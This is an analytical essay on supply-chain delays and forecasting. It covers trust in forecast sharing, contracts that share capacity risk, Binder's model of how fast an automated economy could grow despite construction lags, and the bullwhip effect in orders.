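- A supplier that knew the forecast would add capacity until the chance of selling the last unit fell to 60/75, or 80%. That happens 45 units below the forecast.
- For the two firms together, the last unit is worth building if the chance of selling it is at least 60/100. That gives a capacity 15 units below the forecast.

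A supplier that ignores the forecast has to choose one capacity for every case, and its best choice is about 159 units. When the manufacturer really expects to sell 400, a supplier that believed the forecast would build 355.

Suppliers put some trust in the forecast, although standard theory predicts that they will dismiss it. Leider, Keppler and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for "Trust in Forecast Information Sharing"*, had 90 students at two universities play the game. Manufacturers' reports rose with their true forecasts, and suppliers built more when the reports were higher. Together, these responses imply that each extra unit of true forecast led to about 0.44 units of extra capacity, where full trust would give one and no trust would give none. At a forecast of 400, this implies a capacity of about 280 units. Players met a new stranger in each round, so they had no reputations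 to protect.

Reputation helps reduce delays in industry, but it can also add to them. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) tracked about 3,000 forecast orders from one of the largest chipmakers to 78 suppliers. Only 53% became purchases. Suppliers that had suffered more cancellations took longer to deliver, especially when the industry was busy. Moving an order's delivery date by a month added about a quarter of a month to the wait. The chipmaker also retaliated, cancelling more often with suppliers that had been late. When supply is scarce and rationed, buyers also over-order, a practice called shortage gaming.

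*Sharing forecast information in a supply chain* (Ren, 2003) finds that long relationships are more likely to keep forecasts truthful when the industry is stable and overstatement is easy to detect. AI might make overstatement much easier to detect by checking buyers' claims against their sales and factory data, but an economy in the middle of a takeoff would be unstable.

### Who pays if demand fails

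Suppliers are also sometimes right to doubt a customer's forecast. In 1997 Boeing forecast strong growth, but many of its suppliers did not believe it and could not fill its orders, so the company ran short of parts for its 747s. A year later, after the Asian financial crisis, the suppliers' caution "proved to be a wise decision", according to Cohen and colleagues. If a planner had persuaded them all to expand together, the lead time would have been shorter, but the suppliers would have been left with idle factories.

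The chip manufacturer TSMC faced the same risk in January 2026, when it planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year. The newsletter Stratechery reports that its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" and that careless spending would be "a big disaster". He had spent three or four months asking customers, and their customers, whether demand for AI was real. Reuters' *AI bull case gets its biggest booster* reports that the answers left him "quite satisfied". An AI system could probably do that research in days. It would have more trouble predicting demand several years later, when a new factory opens, because the customers don't know that either.

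Whether to build early then depends on how likely the demand is and how profitable the capacity would be. In the four-tier example, a mine extension started at once is ready 36 months before one that waits for orders. Ignoring interest, starting early pays if the chance that demand appears, multiplied by three years' profit, exceeds the chance that it doesn't, multiplied by the cost of the extension. The owner needs to be at least 63% sure of the demand if the extension would earn 20% of its cost each year, but only 25% sure if it would earn 100%.

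Very profitable growth weakens the incentive problem, provided the mine gets some of the profit. If the mine sells at a fixed price, it doesn't share in that profit, so the product maker, who gains most from an early start, has to find a way to share the risk.

### Sharing the risk, with or without AI

The manufacturer can pay for some of the capacity in advance. In the experiment, each unit of capacity costs 60. If the manufacturer pays 15 of that, it bears a quarter of the cost and keeps a quarter of the retail price, and its best capacity is 15 units below the forecast. The supplier bears three quarters of the cost and receives three quarters of the price, so it wants the same capacity, and the manufacturer no longer has a reason to lie. The supplier gets a larger share of the profit than before, but the firms can split it differently by adjusting the wholesale price, as long as the manufacturer's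 share of the cost matches its share of the revenue.

*Strategic Commitments for an Optimal Capacity Decision Under Asymmetric Forecast Information* (Özer and Wei, 2006) works out two contracts for cases where the supplier can't see the manufacturer's forecast. In one, the manufacturer pays a fee to reserve capacity, and the fee schedule is designed so that the amount it reserves reveals how much it expects to sell. In the other, the manufacturer places a firm order before the supplier builds capacity. A manufacturer with weak prospects would not want to place a large firm order, so the supplier can believe that one that does expects strong sales. With a suitable payback agreement added, the firm order can lead the two companies to the result that a single owner of both would choose.

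Take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay for a minimum quantity even if it doesn't take the goods, work in a similar way. *Supplier Commitment and Production Decisions Under a Forecast-Commitment Contract* analyses a version in which the minimum depends partly on the buyer's own forecast, so a buyer that exaggerates its forecast has to buy more.

The value of these promises depends on the buyer's finances. Patel says that for about four months sellers of compute refused to sign with OpenAI because it didn't have the money, and changed their minds once it had raised enough. The large contracts that AI companies signed in 2025 and 2026 also depend on sellers' confidence that the buyer can pay.

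A company can also buy its supplier. Terwiesch and colleagues point out that this would end deliberate overstatement of forecasts, but the forecasts would still change with the market. Buying a supplier also works poorly when it has many customers, as a steel mill does, since rivals may not want to depend on a mill that a competitor owns. Alternatively, a government can tell every tier of the supply chain to start at once and promise to pay for any capacity that stands idle.

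| Arrangement | Who loses if demand fails | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Prepayment or reservation fee | Mostly the buyer, up to what it paid | Better forecasts of what to reserve |
| Take-or-pay | The buyer, up to the minimum | Checks that both sides keep the terms |
| Vertical integration | The combined firm | Planning across its divisions |
| State direction | Taxpayers | Working out what every tier needs |

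Firms and governments used all four long before modern AI. AI would probably help state direction the most, because officials have to work out the needs of thousands of firms, each with its own reasons to misreport them. Researchers have so far tested AI agents on much smaller planning problems, in simulated supply chains.

AI might also help buyers enforce contracts. Cachon and Lariviere distinguish contracts that bind the supplier to build a given capacity from contracts that leave it room to build less. The difference matters because a supplier that delivers late can usually blame a missing part, and a court can't easily tell whether that is true. A buyer could check this if the supplier shared live data from its factory.

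The harder part is getting buyers to commit. The chipmaker that Terwiesch and colleagues studied was the most important customer in its market, and it used that position to put off firm orders until three to six months before delivery. It knew that an hour's delay in installing capacity could cost it more than $100,000, but it also valued being able to change its mind. An AI planner would get such a buyer to commit earlier only if it made the buyer surer of its needs, or if early supply became valuable enough to outweigh the loss of flexibility.

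In AI hardware, that second condition may already hold. EUV machines make up so little of the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity that a buyer could pay for twice as many as it turned out to need without adding much to its total cost.

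## The case that an automated economy could double every year despite delays

Even if every firm shared one plan and trusted it, machines and factories would still take time to build. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has calculated how fast an economy could grow under those conditions. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. The full calculation is in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) is a shorter version for general readers.

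Binder assumes that AI and robots do all the work and that every industry keeps the methods it used in the United States in 2017. In the basic calculation, all output goes back into expanding production. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analyses show such growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That's fair, since the calculation doesn't tell us whether such automation will happen, but it can still show whether delays alone would keep growth slow if it did.

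### The fastest balanced growth

The calculation uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and American military planners later used them to study how fast industry could remobilise. For each of about 400 industries, the 2017 table gives the dollars of steel, electricity and other inputs that go into one dollar of output. Other government data give the machines and buildings each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, and how fast they wear out.

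If nobody consumes or exports anything, then for every product

output = amount that industries use up + replacements for worn-out capital + new capital.

The last term depends on growth. An industry that needs $2 of machines and buildings per dollar of yearly output, and grows at a rate *g*, has to add 2*g* dollars of them each year for every dollar it produces. In symbols, the whole system is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*,

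where *x* lists the output of every industry, and the tables *A*, *D* and *B* hold the requirements for materials, replacements and capital. Only one value of *g* lets all industries grow in step with positive outputs. This is the *Von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output using given production methods. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it. Solving the equation also gives the mix of industries that can sustain that rate.

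A toy economy shows why the mix matters. Its machine shops and steel mills use the same kind of machine. In a machine shop, one machine makes one new machine a year and uses half a tonne of steel. In a steel mill, one machine makes a tonne of steel a year. Nothing wears out. If the economy has 100 machines, the best split puts 67 in machine shops and 33 in steel mills, which make just enough steel. The stock then grows at a continuous rate of 67% a year, so it doubles in 0.69/0.67 years, or just over a year. If 80 of the 100 machines were in steel mills, the economy could add machines at a rate of only 20 a year, however much steel it made.

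For the United States, Binder first assumes that labour is free. If plants keep their current hours, the growth rate is 0.61 a year. If they run around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance and cooling, the rate rises to 0.85. Binder calls this "emergency" utilisation because it resembles wartime production. The theoretical maximum, with no machine ever stopping, is 1.38.

Binder also counts the cost of robots and computers, assuming $30,000 for a robot body and $425,000 for a data centre server with its share of the building and power supply. Each server does the mental work of about 130 workers, a figure based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. Adding these costs lowers the emergency growth rate from 0.85 to 0.79, which means doubling in under 11 months. In the full series, making robots and chips ten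 times as expensive lowers the rate to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time to 18 months. In the short version for general readers, Binder writes that this increase would not slow growth significantly, which understates how much cheap machine labour matters.

The fast-growing economy looks little like today's.

| Industry | Share of US output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
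| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Robots | not listed | 1.4% |
| Data centres | not listed | 0.5% |

Today's economy grows so much more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of what it makes, and most of its investment replaces capital that has worn out. Building many more factories would be pointless without people to work in them, but an automated economy could manufacture its own workers. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude from theory that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate. Neither result depends on AI making new scientific discoveries.

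### How a delay slows growth

So far, every machine starts work the moment somebody makes it. To add a delay, suppose each unit of capital produces *r* units of new capital a year, but new capital takes a time τ to start working. The working stock *K* then grows according to

d*K*/d*t* = *r K*(*t* − τ),

because the capital that starts work today came from the smaller economy of a time τ ago. If the stock grows at a steady rate *g*, it was smaller then by a factor of e^(−*g*τ). This gives

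*g* = *r* e^(−*g*τ).

Multiplying both sides by τe^(*g*τ) turns this into *g*τ e^(*g*τ) = *r*τ. Mathematicians write the solution with the Lambert function *W*, where *W*(*y*) is the number *w* for which *w*e^*w* = *y*. So

*g* = *W*(*r*τ)/τ.

The table uses *r* = 0.8, close to the emergency rate. Its last column gives the whole economy's pipeline inventory, *K*(e^(*g*τ) − 1).

| Lag | Growth rate, per year | Doubling time | Unfinished capital per 100 units at work |
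|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 10 months | 0 |
| 3 months | 0.68 | 12 months | 18 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months | 63 |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months | 112 |

The economy can double in less than two years despite a two-year lag between investment and production, because builders can start each round of factories before the previous round is finished. Buyers of gas turbines similarly pay years ahead. At that growth rate, however, more than half of all capital is unfinished and producing nothing.

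Better machines raise growth less when the lag is long. With a one-year lag, tripling *r* from 0.8 to 2.4 raises the growth rate only from 0.49 to 0.94. Each unit of capital in use produces three times as much, but faster growth also ties up a larger share of capital in unfinished projects.

When the lag τ is short compared with the doubling time, *g* is close to *r*, and better production methods are the main way to speed up growth. When the lag is long, *g* depends mostly on τ and only logarithmically on *r*. The changeover comes at *g*τ = 1, where the economy grows 2.7-fold in one lag. At *r* = 0.8 and a one-year lag, *g*τ is about 0.5. Doubling *r* would then raise growth by 54%, while halving the lag would raise it by 21%. If *r* were ten times as high, doubling it would raise growth by only 28%, while halving the lag would raise it by 50%. Faster construction therefore increases growth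 more as production methods improve.

Neither the formula nor the long-lag result is new to economics. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) describes a growth model, following Bambi (2008), in which capital becomes productive only after a fixed delay. In such a model, a burst of orders leads to a burst of new capacity after that delay. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) finds that the speed of installation limits the spread of technologies that take long to build, such as power plants, even when money for expansion is unlimited.

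A single fixed lag is a simplification. If some capital arrives quickly and some slowly, with waits that follow an exponential distribution around the same average, growth is slightly faster. With *r* = 0.8 and an average wait of one year, it is 0.52 a year instead of 0.49, because the early arrivals start producing before the rest arrives. This gain depends on the early arrivals being useful by themselves. If a factory has all its machines but no transformer, it produces nothing, so the slowest delivery sets the lag.

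### What the full model gives

Binder builds the same idea into the 398-industry model by increasing each capital requirement to account for the time that goods spend unfinished. The size of the increase and the growth rate depend on each other, so the computer tries a rate, solves the model and repeats until the rate it tried matches the solution. *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts with one lag for buildings and another for everything else.

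The one-line formula reproduces the full model almost exactly if we average the two lags and set *r* to 0.79. This works because buildings and equipment have about equal weight in the fast-growing economy.

| Lag for equipment | Lag for buildings | Growth rate, full model | Growth rate, one-line formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 5 weeks | 6 months | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 0.58 | 0.59 |
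| none | 2 years | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 6 months | 2 years | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The agreement means that the effect of delays depends little on the details of the supply chain, provided the industries are in the right proportions, so the average lag is the figure that needs justifying.

In this model, the lag for a building is about half its construction time, because builders commit materials over the course of the project. In a one-year build, the average dollar waits about six months. Most factories take one to two years to build. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could cut this to three to six months, in line with the fastest builds today, which would make the average lag for buildings two or three months. In the model, a three-month lag for buildings and a five-week lag for equipment give growth of 0.70 a year. A six-month lag, which matches the one-year build already normal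 for many factories, still gives 0.66, so this part of the argument does not depend on record construction speeds.

A later part of the series gives each industry its own lag, adds time for transport and for commissioning complex plants such as chip factories, and removes all time spent on permits. The resulting growth rate is 0.68 a year. The same part gives the simpler model's result as 0.63, although the original table has 0.66 for the same lags. Across these estimates, delays reduce the growth rate by between a seventh and a fifth, and the economy still doubles in about a year.

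Binder's growth estimate rises when production methods can change. An automated firm needs no offices, driver's cabs or payroll department, and removing what exists only for human workers raises the estimated growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Machines could also be cheaper and wear out sooner, which makes sense in an economy that doubles every year because a machine that lasts 30 years spends most of its life as a negligible part of the capital stock. Robot labour is cheap enough to make older, labour-intensive methods attractive again. A steel mill from 1947, for example, used more workers but less capital per tonne than a modern one. With such changes, Binder's central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

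I put less weight on that range than on the basic result, because the estimates of how much cheaper each kind of machine could become are judgements by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, not based on measurements. Lags also matter more at these speeds. With an average lag of 0.3 years, growing at 1 a year requires an *r* of 1.35 and growing at 2 a year requires 3.6, so the economy would have to become 2.7 times as productive to double its growth rate.

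### Whether an order backlog counts as a delay

The lags exclude time spent in order queues. For a power transformer, the series uses the three months it takes to fabricate one, although the average buyer in 2025 waited 128 weeks. It uses nine to twelve months for aircraft and twelve for ships, though customers may wait years for either. If all capital took 128 weeks to arrive, the formula would give a growth rate of 0.34 and a doubling time of two years, compared with about one year for a three-month lag.

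On a balanced path, leaving them out is reasonable. Delay slows growth because it ties up steel, copper and machine time in things that do not yet produce anything. In the example transformer plant, only the 25 units in production contain any copper, and work on the other 225 orders has not started. A buyer who knows what it will need can order 128 weeks early and receive the transformer when its factory is ready. Transformer plants on this path also grow at the same rate as their customers, so no overload builds up.

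This assumes very good foresight. A buyer that orders 128 weeks ahead, expecting growth of 0.7 a year, will have ordered 28% too much if growth is 0.6. A long order book is therefore harmless only if forecasts are accurate, and they must be more accurate the faster the economy grows.

High utilisation is also a problem for the model, because Binder's faster benchmarks assume that plants use nearly all their available hours, which is when queues are longest. Even if good planning kept the queues short, an economy with every machine running 168 hours a week would have no spare time to recover from a breakdown. I therefore think the emergency benchmark is a better guide, though a real economy would probably hold some capacity in reserve and grow a little more slowly than that benchmark implies.

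This reasoning fails when the economy is far from balance, as it would be at the start. When full automation first became possible, transformer plants would be sized for today's demand. Orders would immediately exceed capacity, and buyers who hadn't foreseen the boom couldn't have ordered 128 weeks earlier. A finished factory waiting for its transformer ties up as much capital as a half-built one, so the queue for one component would act like a longer construction time for everything that needs it.

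### Getting from today's economy to the fast one

The toy economy with 80 of its 100 machines in steel mills has the same problem. Its best plan is to put every new machine into the machine shops until the mills and shops are in balance. Machine output starts at 20 a year and grows quickly, but the total stock takes 1.8 years to double. The next doubling takes 1.05 years, because by then the economy has almost the right mix.

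For the United States, Binder models the transition with 71 industries instead of 398 to keep the computation manageable. A planner decides at each moment how much each industry produces and where new capital goes. No industry can produce more than its installed capital allows, and households keep consuming what they do today. The best strategy is to move towards the fast-growing mix first, almost regardless of what the planner eventually wants to produce. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey will detour to reach a fast road.

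Machinery and metals double within months, because the economy makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Utilities, such as electricity, are the slowest to double because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital to expand. Energy is also an input to everything else, so utility output is a reasonable proxy for the size of the economy.

Without construction lags, and with plants running around the clock, utilities' output doubles in 2.4 years. With an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years, doubling takes about four years. Binder expects electricity generation to double again in another two years. He also expects robot production to grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units a year within a few years.

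The results also depend on how much of its output the economy reinvests. The table gives the time for utilities' output to double.

| Average lag | First doubling, 50% reinvested | Second doubling, 50% reinvested | First doubling, 30% reinvested | Second doubling, 30% reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
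| 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years | 6.7 years | more than 3.3 years |

Lags slow growth far more here than on the balanced path. At 50% reinvestment, a six-month lag adds 1.7 years to the first doubling, compared with less than four months per doubling in the one-line formula. This is probably because the work has to happen in sequence. Machine shops must make more machine tools before those tools can make turbines, and the lag applies again at each step. The model also starts with nothing on order, so no new capital arrives until the first lag has passed. This is a little too pessimistic, because real economies always have some projects under way.

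Binder names two other simplifications, one that makes growth look too fast and one that makes it look too slow. The model assumes that automated construction works well from the first day, when in practice there would be a period of learning and investors might hesitate. But it also starts from today's economy, which may have shifted a long way towards machinery and power by the time AI can do every job. Tearing down existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, even if builders could reuse all of the material, because most of those buildings are still needed or are houses, which are of little use to a factory.

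The coarse division into industries is a more serious weakness. The government's 71-industry table groups power transformers with household appliances and other electrical equipment, so the model lets spare capacity in that industry make any of these products. But a washing machine plant cannot wind a 400-ton transformer, and general electrical capacity cannot make up for missing bushings. The four-year estimate is therefore probably too short, by an amount that depends on how fast people, or AI, can find the narrow bottlenecks and redesign around them.

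### Could chips hold it up?

Some readers of the series thought leading-edge chips were the most likely bottleneck. One argued that doubling their production every year with current technology would be hard because the industry is extremely complex and has long lead times. The reader added that nobody knows whether much higher spending would overcome these problems. Chips might not limit the first doubling of the economy, but they could limit the fourth. Another reader pointed out that lithography for the most advanced chips might be hard to expand quickly, even if production of older kinds were not.

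Binder, commenting as djbinder, replied that the first part of the series calculates how fast the economy could grow if it were already arranged for growth. Binder argued that chips are a small part of the capital such an economy would need, even under pessimistic cost estimates, and that a larger chip industry can make up for its longer lead times. But Binder had not studied the question in detail and accepted that a chip bottleneck might be "hidden within a larger sector".

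We can check this roughly against the limit that EUV lithography sets on chip production. Patel estimates that the world could make at most about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030. In Binder's model, a server draws 12 kilowatts and replaces 130 workers, or about 92 watts per worker. Replacing all 160 million or so American workers would take about 15 gigawatts. If the need for chips doubled with the economy, the fourth doubling would require another 120 gigawatts and the fifth another 240, so lithography would become a limit at about the fifth.

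That calculation supports Binder on the first few doublings and the critics on the later ones. The result depends heavily on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. If it takes ten times as much as Binder assumes, the first doubling needs 150 gigawatts and the second needs 300, and chips become a bottleneck almost immediately. The calculation also overstates the chip supply by giving the automated economy every advanced chip, with none left for phones or AI companies' own research. On the other hand, AI chips do more computing per watt each year, and lithography would not stay the same for five years while the rest of the economy grew 32-fold.

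### What people consume

The basic calculation assumes that all output is reinvested, leaving nothing for people to consume. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, as would the goods and services available to people. The one-line formula, with an average lag of 0.3 years, gives a slightly longer doubling time of 23 months. Halving reinvestment cuts the growth rate by a little less than half, because delays hold back a slower-growing economy less.

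The Ramsey model is economists' standard way to estimate how much people would choose to reinvest. In this model, the best growth rate is (*g* − ρ)/θ, where *g* is the fastest possible rate, ρ measures how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Binder's results fit a ρ of 10% a year and a θ of 1.5. With construction lags and more expensive raw materials, the emergency growth rate *g* is 0.59. The formula lowers it to 0.32, or a doubling every 2.2 years. This is the largest single reduction in the calculation, and it reflects people's preferences about consumption rather than limits on production.

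Competition could push reinvestment higher. Suppose two countries start out equal, each with a maximum growth rate of 0.8, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. Countries that fear each other, and companies that want market share, would have strong reasons not to consume more than their rivals.

One reader of the series asked who would buy the output of an economy that doubled every month, since people can use only so many cars. At maximum growth, much of the output is machinery, metal and buildings, which other factory owners would buy. Growth therefore depends on owners wanting more capacity for its own sake, for weapons, or to keep up with rivals, rather than on consumers. I can easily imagine owners wanting this for a few doublings, but less easily for twenty.

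### Running down the mines and oil fields

Rapid growth would use up the best deposits first, and each further tonne would then take more digging and machinery. Binder tests this by raising the capital that mining needs. Ignoring lags, the emergency growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.70 if all extraction needed twice as much capital, and to 0.50 if it needed five times as much.

Oil and gas account for about two thirds of that effect. Doubling the capital needed for copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining changes the rate by less than 0.01. Copper is getting harder to extract. Mines now dig ore with about 0.5% copper, compared with 2% in 1900, and Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would need 3.3 times as much mining capital per tonne. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, including transformers, though aluminium transformers would be about 1.3 times as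 large.

Oil is the main constraint, because people have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Coal could last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder therefore models an economy that runs on electricity. At the costs expected in 2030, the growth rate would be 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four-hour batteries, compared with 0.79 for today's mix of fuels. The solar figure is probably too high, because four hours of storage is not enough for a grid that relies on solar power.

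An average construction lag of 0.3 years lowers growth from the solar figure to about 0.40 a year, and consuming half of all output lowers it further, to about 0.21. The economy would then double every 3.3 years rather than every year, which is still about seven times as fast as an economy that grows 3% a year.

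## Why orders swing more than demand, and what information can fix

On Binder's balanced path, orders at every tier grow in step with final output. Real orders are much less steady. Babies use nappies at an almost constant rate, and shop sales vary only a little. But when managers at Procter & Gamble, which makes Pampers, looked at their distributors' orders, they found much bigger swings than in shop sales, and the company's own orders to its suppliers swung even more. They called this the bullwhip effect, after the way a flick of the wrist travels along a whip. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, by Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, describes the case for managers.

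Swings like these lengthen lead times. A supplier whose orders alternate between 60 and 140 a month must either pay for capacity of 140, much of which stands idle in the slow months, or build for 100 and let a queue form in the busy months. If the swings come from poor information, AI planners could remove them, and existing factories would deliver sooner without new machines. But if some of the swings come from the nature of machines and buildings, AI planners could predict those but not remove them.

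According to *The bullwhip effect* (Fransoo and Udenio, 2021), the engineer Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) first described the mechanism in the late 1950s. He attributed it to delay. A manager who is short of stock orders more, sees a week later that stock is still low, and orders more again. When all the orders arrive together, the manager stops ordering for a while. People handle such delays badly. In the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a four-tier supply chain, players tend to forget the stock they have ordered but not yet received.

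Careful managers can avoid forgetfulness, but that isn't enough to prevent amplification, because Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang also proved in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997) that perfectly rational firms amplify too. They start with a shop whose past sales don't help predict future sales, whose supplier always delivers in full after a fixed time, and which faces no ordering costs and a constant price. The shop's best policy is to reorder exactly what it sold, so its orders swing only as much as its sales. Dropping any one of these four conditions produces amplification.

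### Four reasons a sensible buyer amplifies

Suppose past sales do help predict future sales, because half of any rise in sales carries over into the following week. A shop that sells 20 units more than usual should expect to sell 10 more than usual next week, 5 more the week after, and so on. It has to replace the extra 20 and also raise its stock to cover the extra sales it now expects. It orders 30 more than usual if deliveries are immediate, and 39 more if they take four weeks, because its stock then has to cover a longer period of higher demand.

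The variance of the shop's orders (the average squared distance from their mean) is then 1.75 times the variance of its sales with immediate delivery and 2.9 times with a four-week wait. The shop already makes the best possible forecast from its past sales, so a different formula would not help. To forecast better, it would have to learn of the rise before it happened.

*Batched orders* come from the fixed cost of ordering. Procter & Gamble once estimated that each invoice cost it between $35 and $75 to process, and a full truck is much cheaper per item than a half-empty one, so buyers save up their needs and order occasionally. How much this hurts the supplier depends on whether they all order at the same time. Take 23 shops that each sell about 10 units a day, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 3. Their combined sales are 230 a day, give or take 14. If each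 shop orders once in a five-day week, the supplier's daily orders have these standard deviations, by Lee and colleagues' formulas:

| When the shops order | Standard deviation of daily orders |
|---|---|
| Spread as evenly as possible over the week | 28 |
| Each on a random day | 97 |
| All on the same day | 460 |

Some manufacturers are close to the bottom row. More than 70% of their monthly orders arrive in the last week, because their customers all run their planning software on the same monthly cycle.

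*Price changes* have a similar effect. A shop whose supplier holds occasional sales will fill its storeroom during one, then order little or nothing until stock runs down. At one time, about 80% of transactions between grocery manufacturers and distributors were purchases ahead of need, usually because of a special offer.

The fourth cause is shortage gaming, or over-ordering when supply is rationed. Suppose a supplier has 80 units and two customers who need 50 each. It divides the units in proportion to orders, so if both order 50, each gets 40. If one orders 75, it gets 80 × 75/125 = 48 and the other gets 32. Next time both order 75, and each gets 40 again, but the supplier now has orders for 150 units when the real need is 100.

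When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, orders surged, and managers could not tell how many were real. Once the company lifted the limits, many resellers cancelled, and the surplus stock and unnecessary capacity cost it millions of dollars. In the 1980s, computer makers placed duplicate orders for memory chips with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. In both cases, the false orders came when suppliers most needed to know whether to expand.

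### How much sharing demand data helps

The usual remedy is to let every tier see what final customers are buying. A formula in *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, shows how much this helps. In the simplest case, a shop's sales vary at random around a fixed average that the shop doesn't know. In each period, the shop forecasts sales as the average of the last *p* periods and tries to have enough goods in stock and on order to last *L* periods. *L* is the lead time, counted so that *L* = 1 means goods ordered at the end of one period arrive at the start of the next.

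Take *p* = 10 and *L* = 2, and suppose the shop normally sells 100 but has one period of 120. The ten-period average rises by 2, so the target for stock rises by 4 and the shop orders 124. Ten periods later, the 120 drops out of the average. The target falls by 4 and the shop orders 96, although it is still selling 100. In general, the order is

order = (1 + *L*/*p*) × latest sales − (*L*/*p*) × sales *p* periods earlier.

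Sales in different periods are independent, so the variance of the orders is (1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² times the variance of sales. Multiplying out gives

order variance / demand variance ≥ 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*².

It is a lower bound because a shop that also adjusts a safety stock will usually swing more.

For this shop the bound is 1.48. If the next tier sees only the shop's orders, it treats them as its demand and amplifies their variance by another factor of 1.48, and so on up the chain. If every tier sees the shop's sales, they can all use the same forecast. Each tier's target must still cover its own lead time and the lead times of the tiers below it, so the fourth tier multiplies any change in the forecast by 8 periods rather than 2. The table gives the bound at each tier as a multiple of the variance of final demand.

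| Tier placing the order | *L* = 2, no sharing | *L* = 2, shared data | *L* = 1, no sharing | *L* = 1, shared data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Second | 2.19 | 2.12 | 1.49 | 1.48 |
| Third | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.82 | 1.78 |
| Fourth | 4.80 | 3.88 | 2.22 | 2.12 |

Sharing data cuts the fourth tier's figure from 4.8 to 3.9. Halving the lead time without sharing data cuts it to 2.2, and sharing then makes almost no further difference. A planner that shortens queues therefore also makes orders steadier by reducing lead times, and steadier orders shorten queues further. *The bullwhip effect* (2004), a simulation study that reproduces Chen and colleagues' results, finds that unpredictable lead times make amplification worse, so reliable delivery should also help.

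This ranking depends only on the ratio of *L* to *p*, though, and the advantage of shorter lead times disappears once the lead time is about as long as the period that firms average over. When both are 10 periods, the fourth tier's bound is 625 without sharing, 41 with it, and 39 if lead times halve instead. When the lead time is 20 periods and firms still average over 10, the bound is 145 with sharing and 625 with halved lead times. Figures this large can't describe real orders, because the model lets firms return unwanted goods for free and so allows orders below zero. But they do suggest that shared data helps most for products like transformers, which have long lead times and whose buyers may be forecasting from a year or two of recent demand.

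Doubling *p* reduces the extra swing in orders exactly as much as halving *L*, and it requires only patience. Chen and colleagues therefore advise firms with long lead times to use more history. But a firm that averages over many periods is slow to notice a lasting change in demand. Their model has no lasting changes in demand, so a shop that knew this would keep its forecast fixed and pass on no extra swing. In real life, it is hard to tell a lasting change from a random one, and a superhuman forecaster should do this better than a moving average.

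### Why orders for machines swing anyway

Shops and warehouses can at least aim for orders that match sales, but machine makers can't, because their customers don't buy machines at the rate they use them. Suppose an industry has 1,000 machines and replaces the 100 that wear out each year. Then demand for its product rises by 10%.

| Year | Machines wanted | Replacements | Extra machines | Orders |
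|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Expansion | 1,100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| After | 1,100 | 110 | 0 | 110 |

A 10% rise in demand doubles orders for one year, then they fall by almost half. Economists call this the *accelerator effect*, and it is stronger for long-lived equipment. If the machines lasted 40 years and users replaced only 25 a year, the same expansion would raise orders fivefold, to 125.

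Perfect information would let users in this example change the timing of their orders, but it wouldn't reduce the total, because the industry would still need 100 extra machines. With two years' notice, users could order about 150 machines each year instead of 100 and then 200, but 50 machines would stand idle for a year. They could also keep some worn-out machines running a little longer.

The machine maker also wouldn't double its factory for a single good year. If it can make 120 machines a year, most of them replace old ones, and the industry takes about seven years to reach 1,100 machines. If it can make 150, the industry gets there in a little over two years. How long the boom lasts therefore depends heavily on the maker's spare capacity. Sharing information between the two firms would not shorten the resulting queue, even though the queue looks like bad planning from outside.

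Anderson, Fine and colleagues (1995), in *Upstream Volatility in the Supply Chain*, studied this in the American machine tool industry, which makes powered machines that cut and form metal. From the 1970s to the early 1990s, gross domestic product usually changed by no more than 2% or 3% a year, while machine tool orders could change by more than 50%. Kallenberg and Fine (1996), in *Analysis and Business Cycles in the U.S. Machine Tool Industry*, reported that the gap between peak and trough was often more than 100% of average sales.

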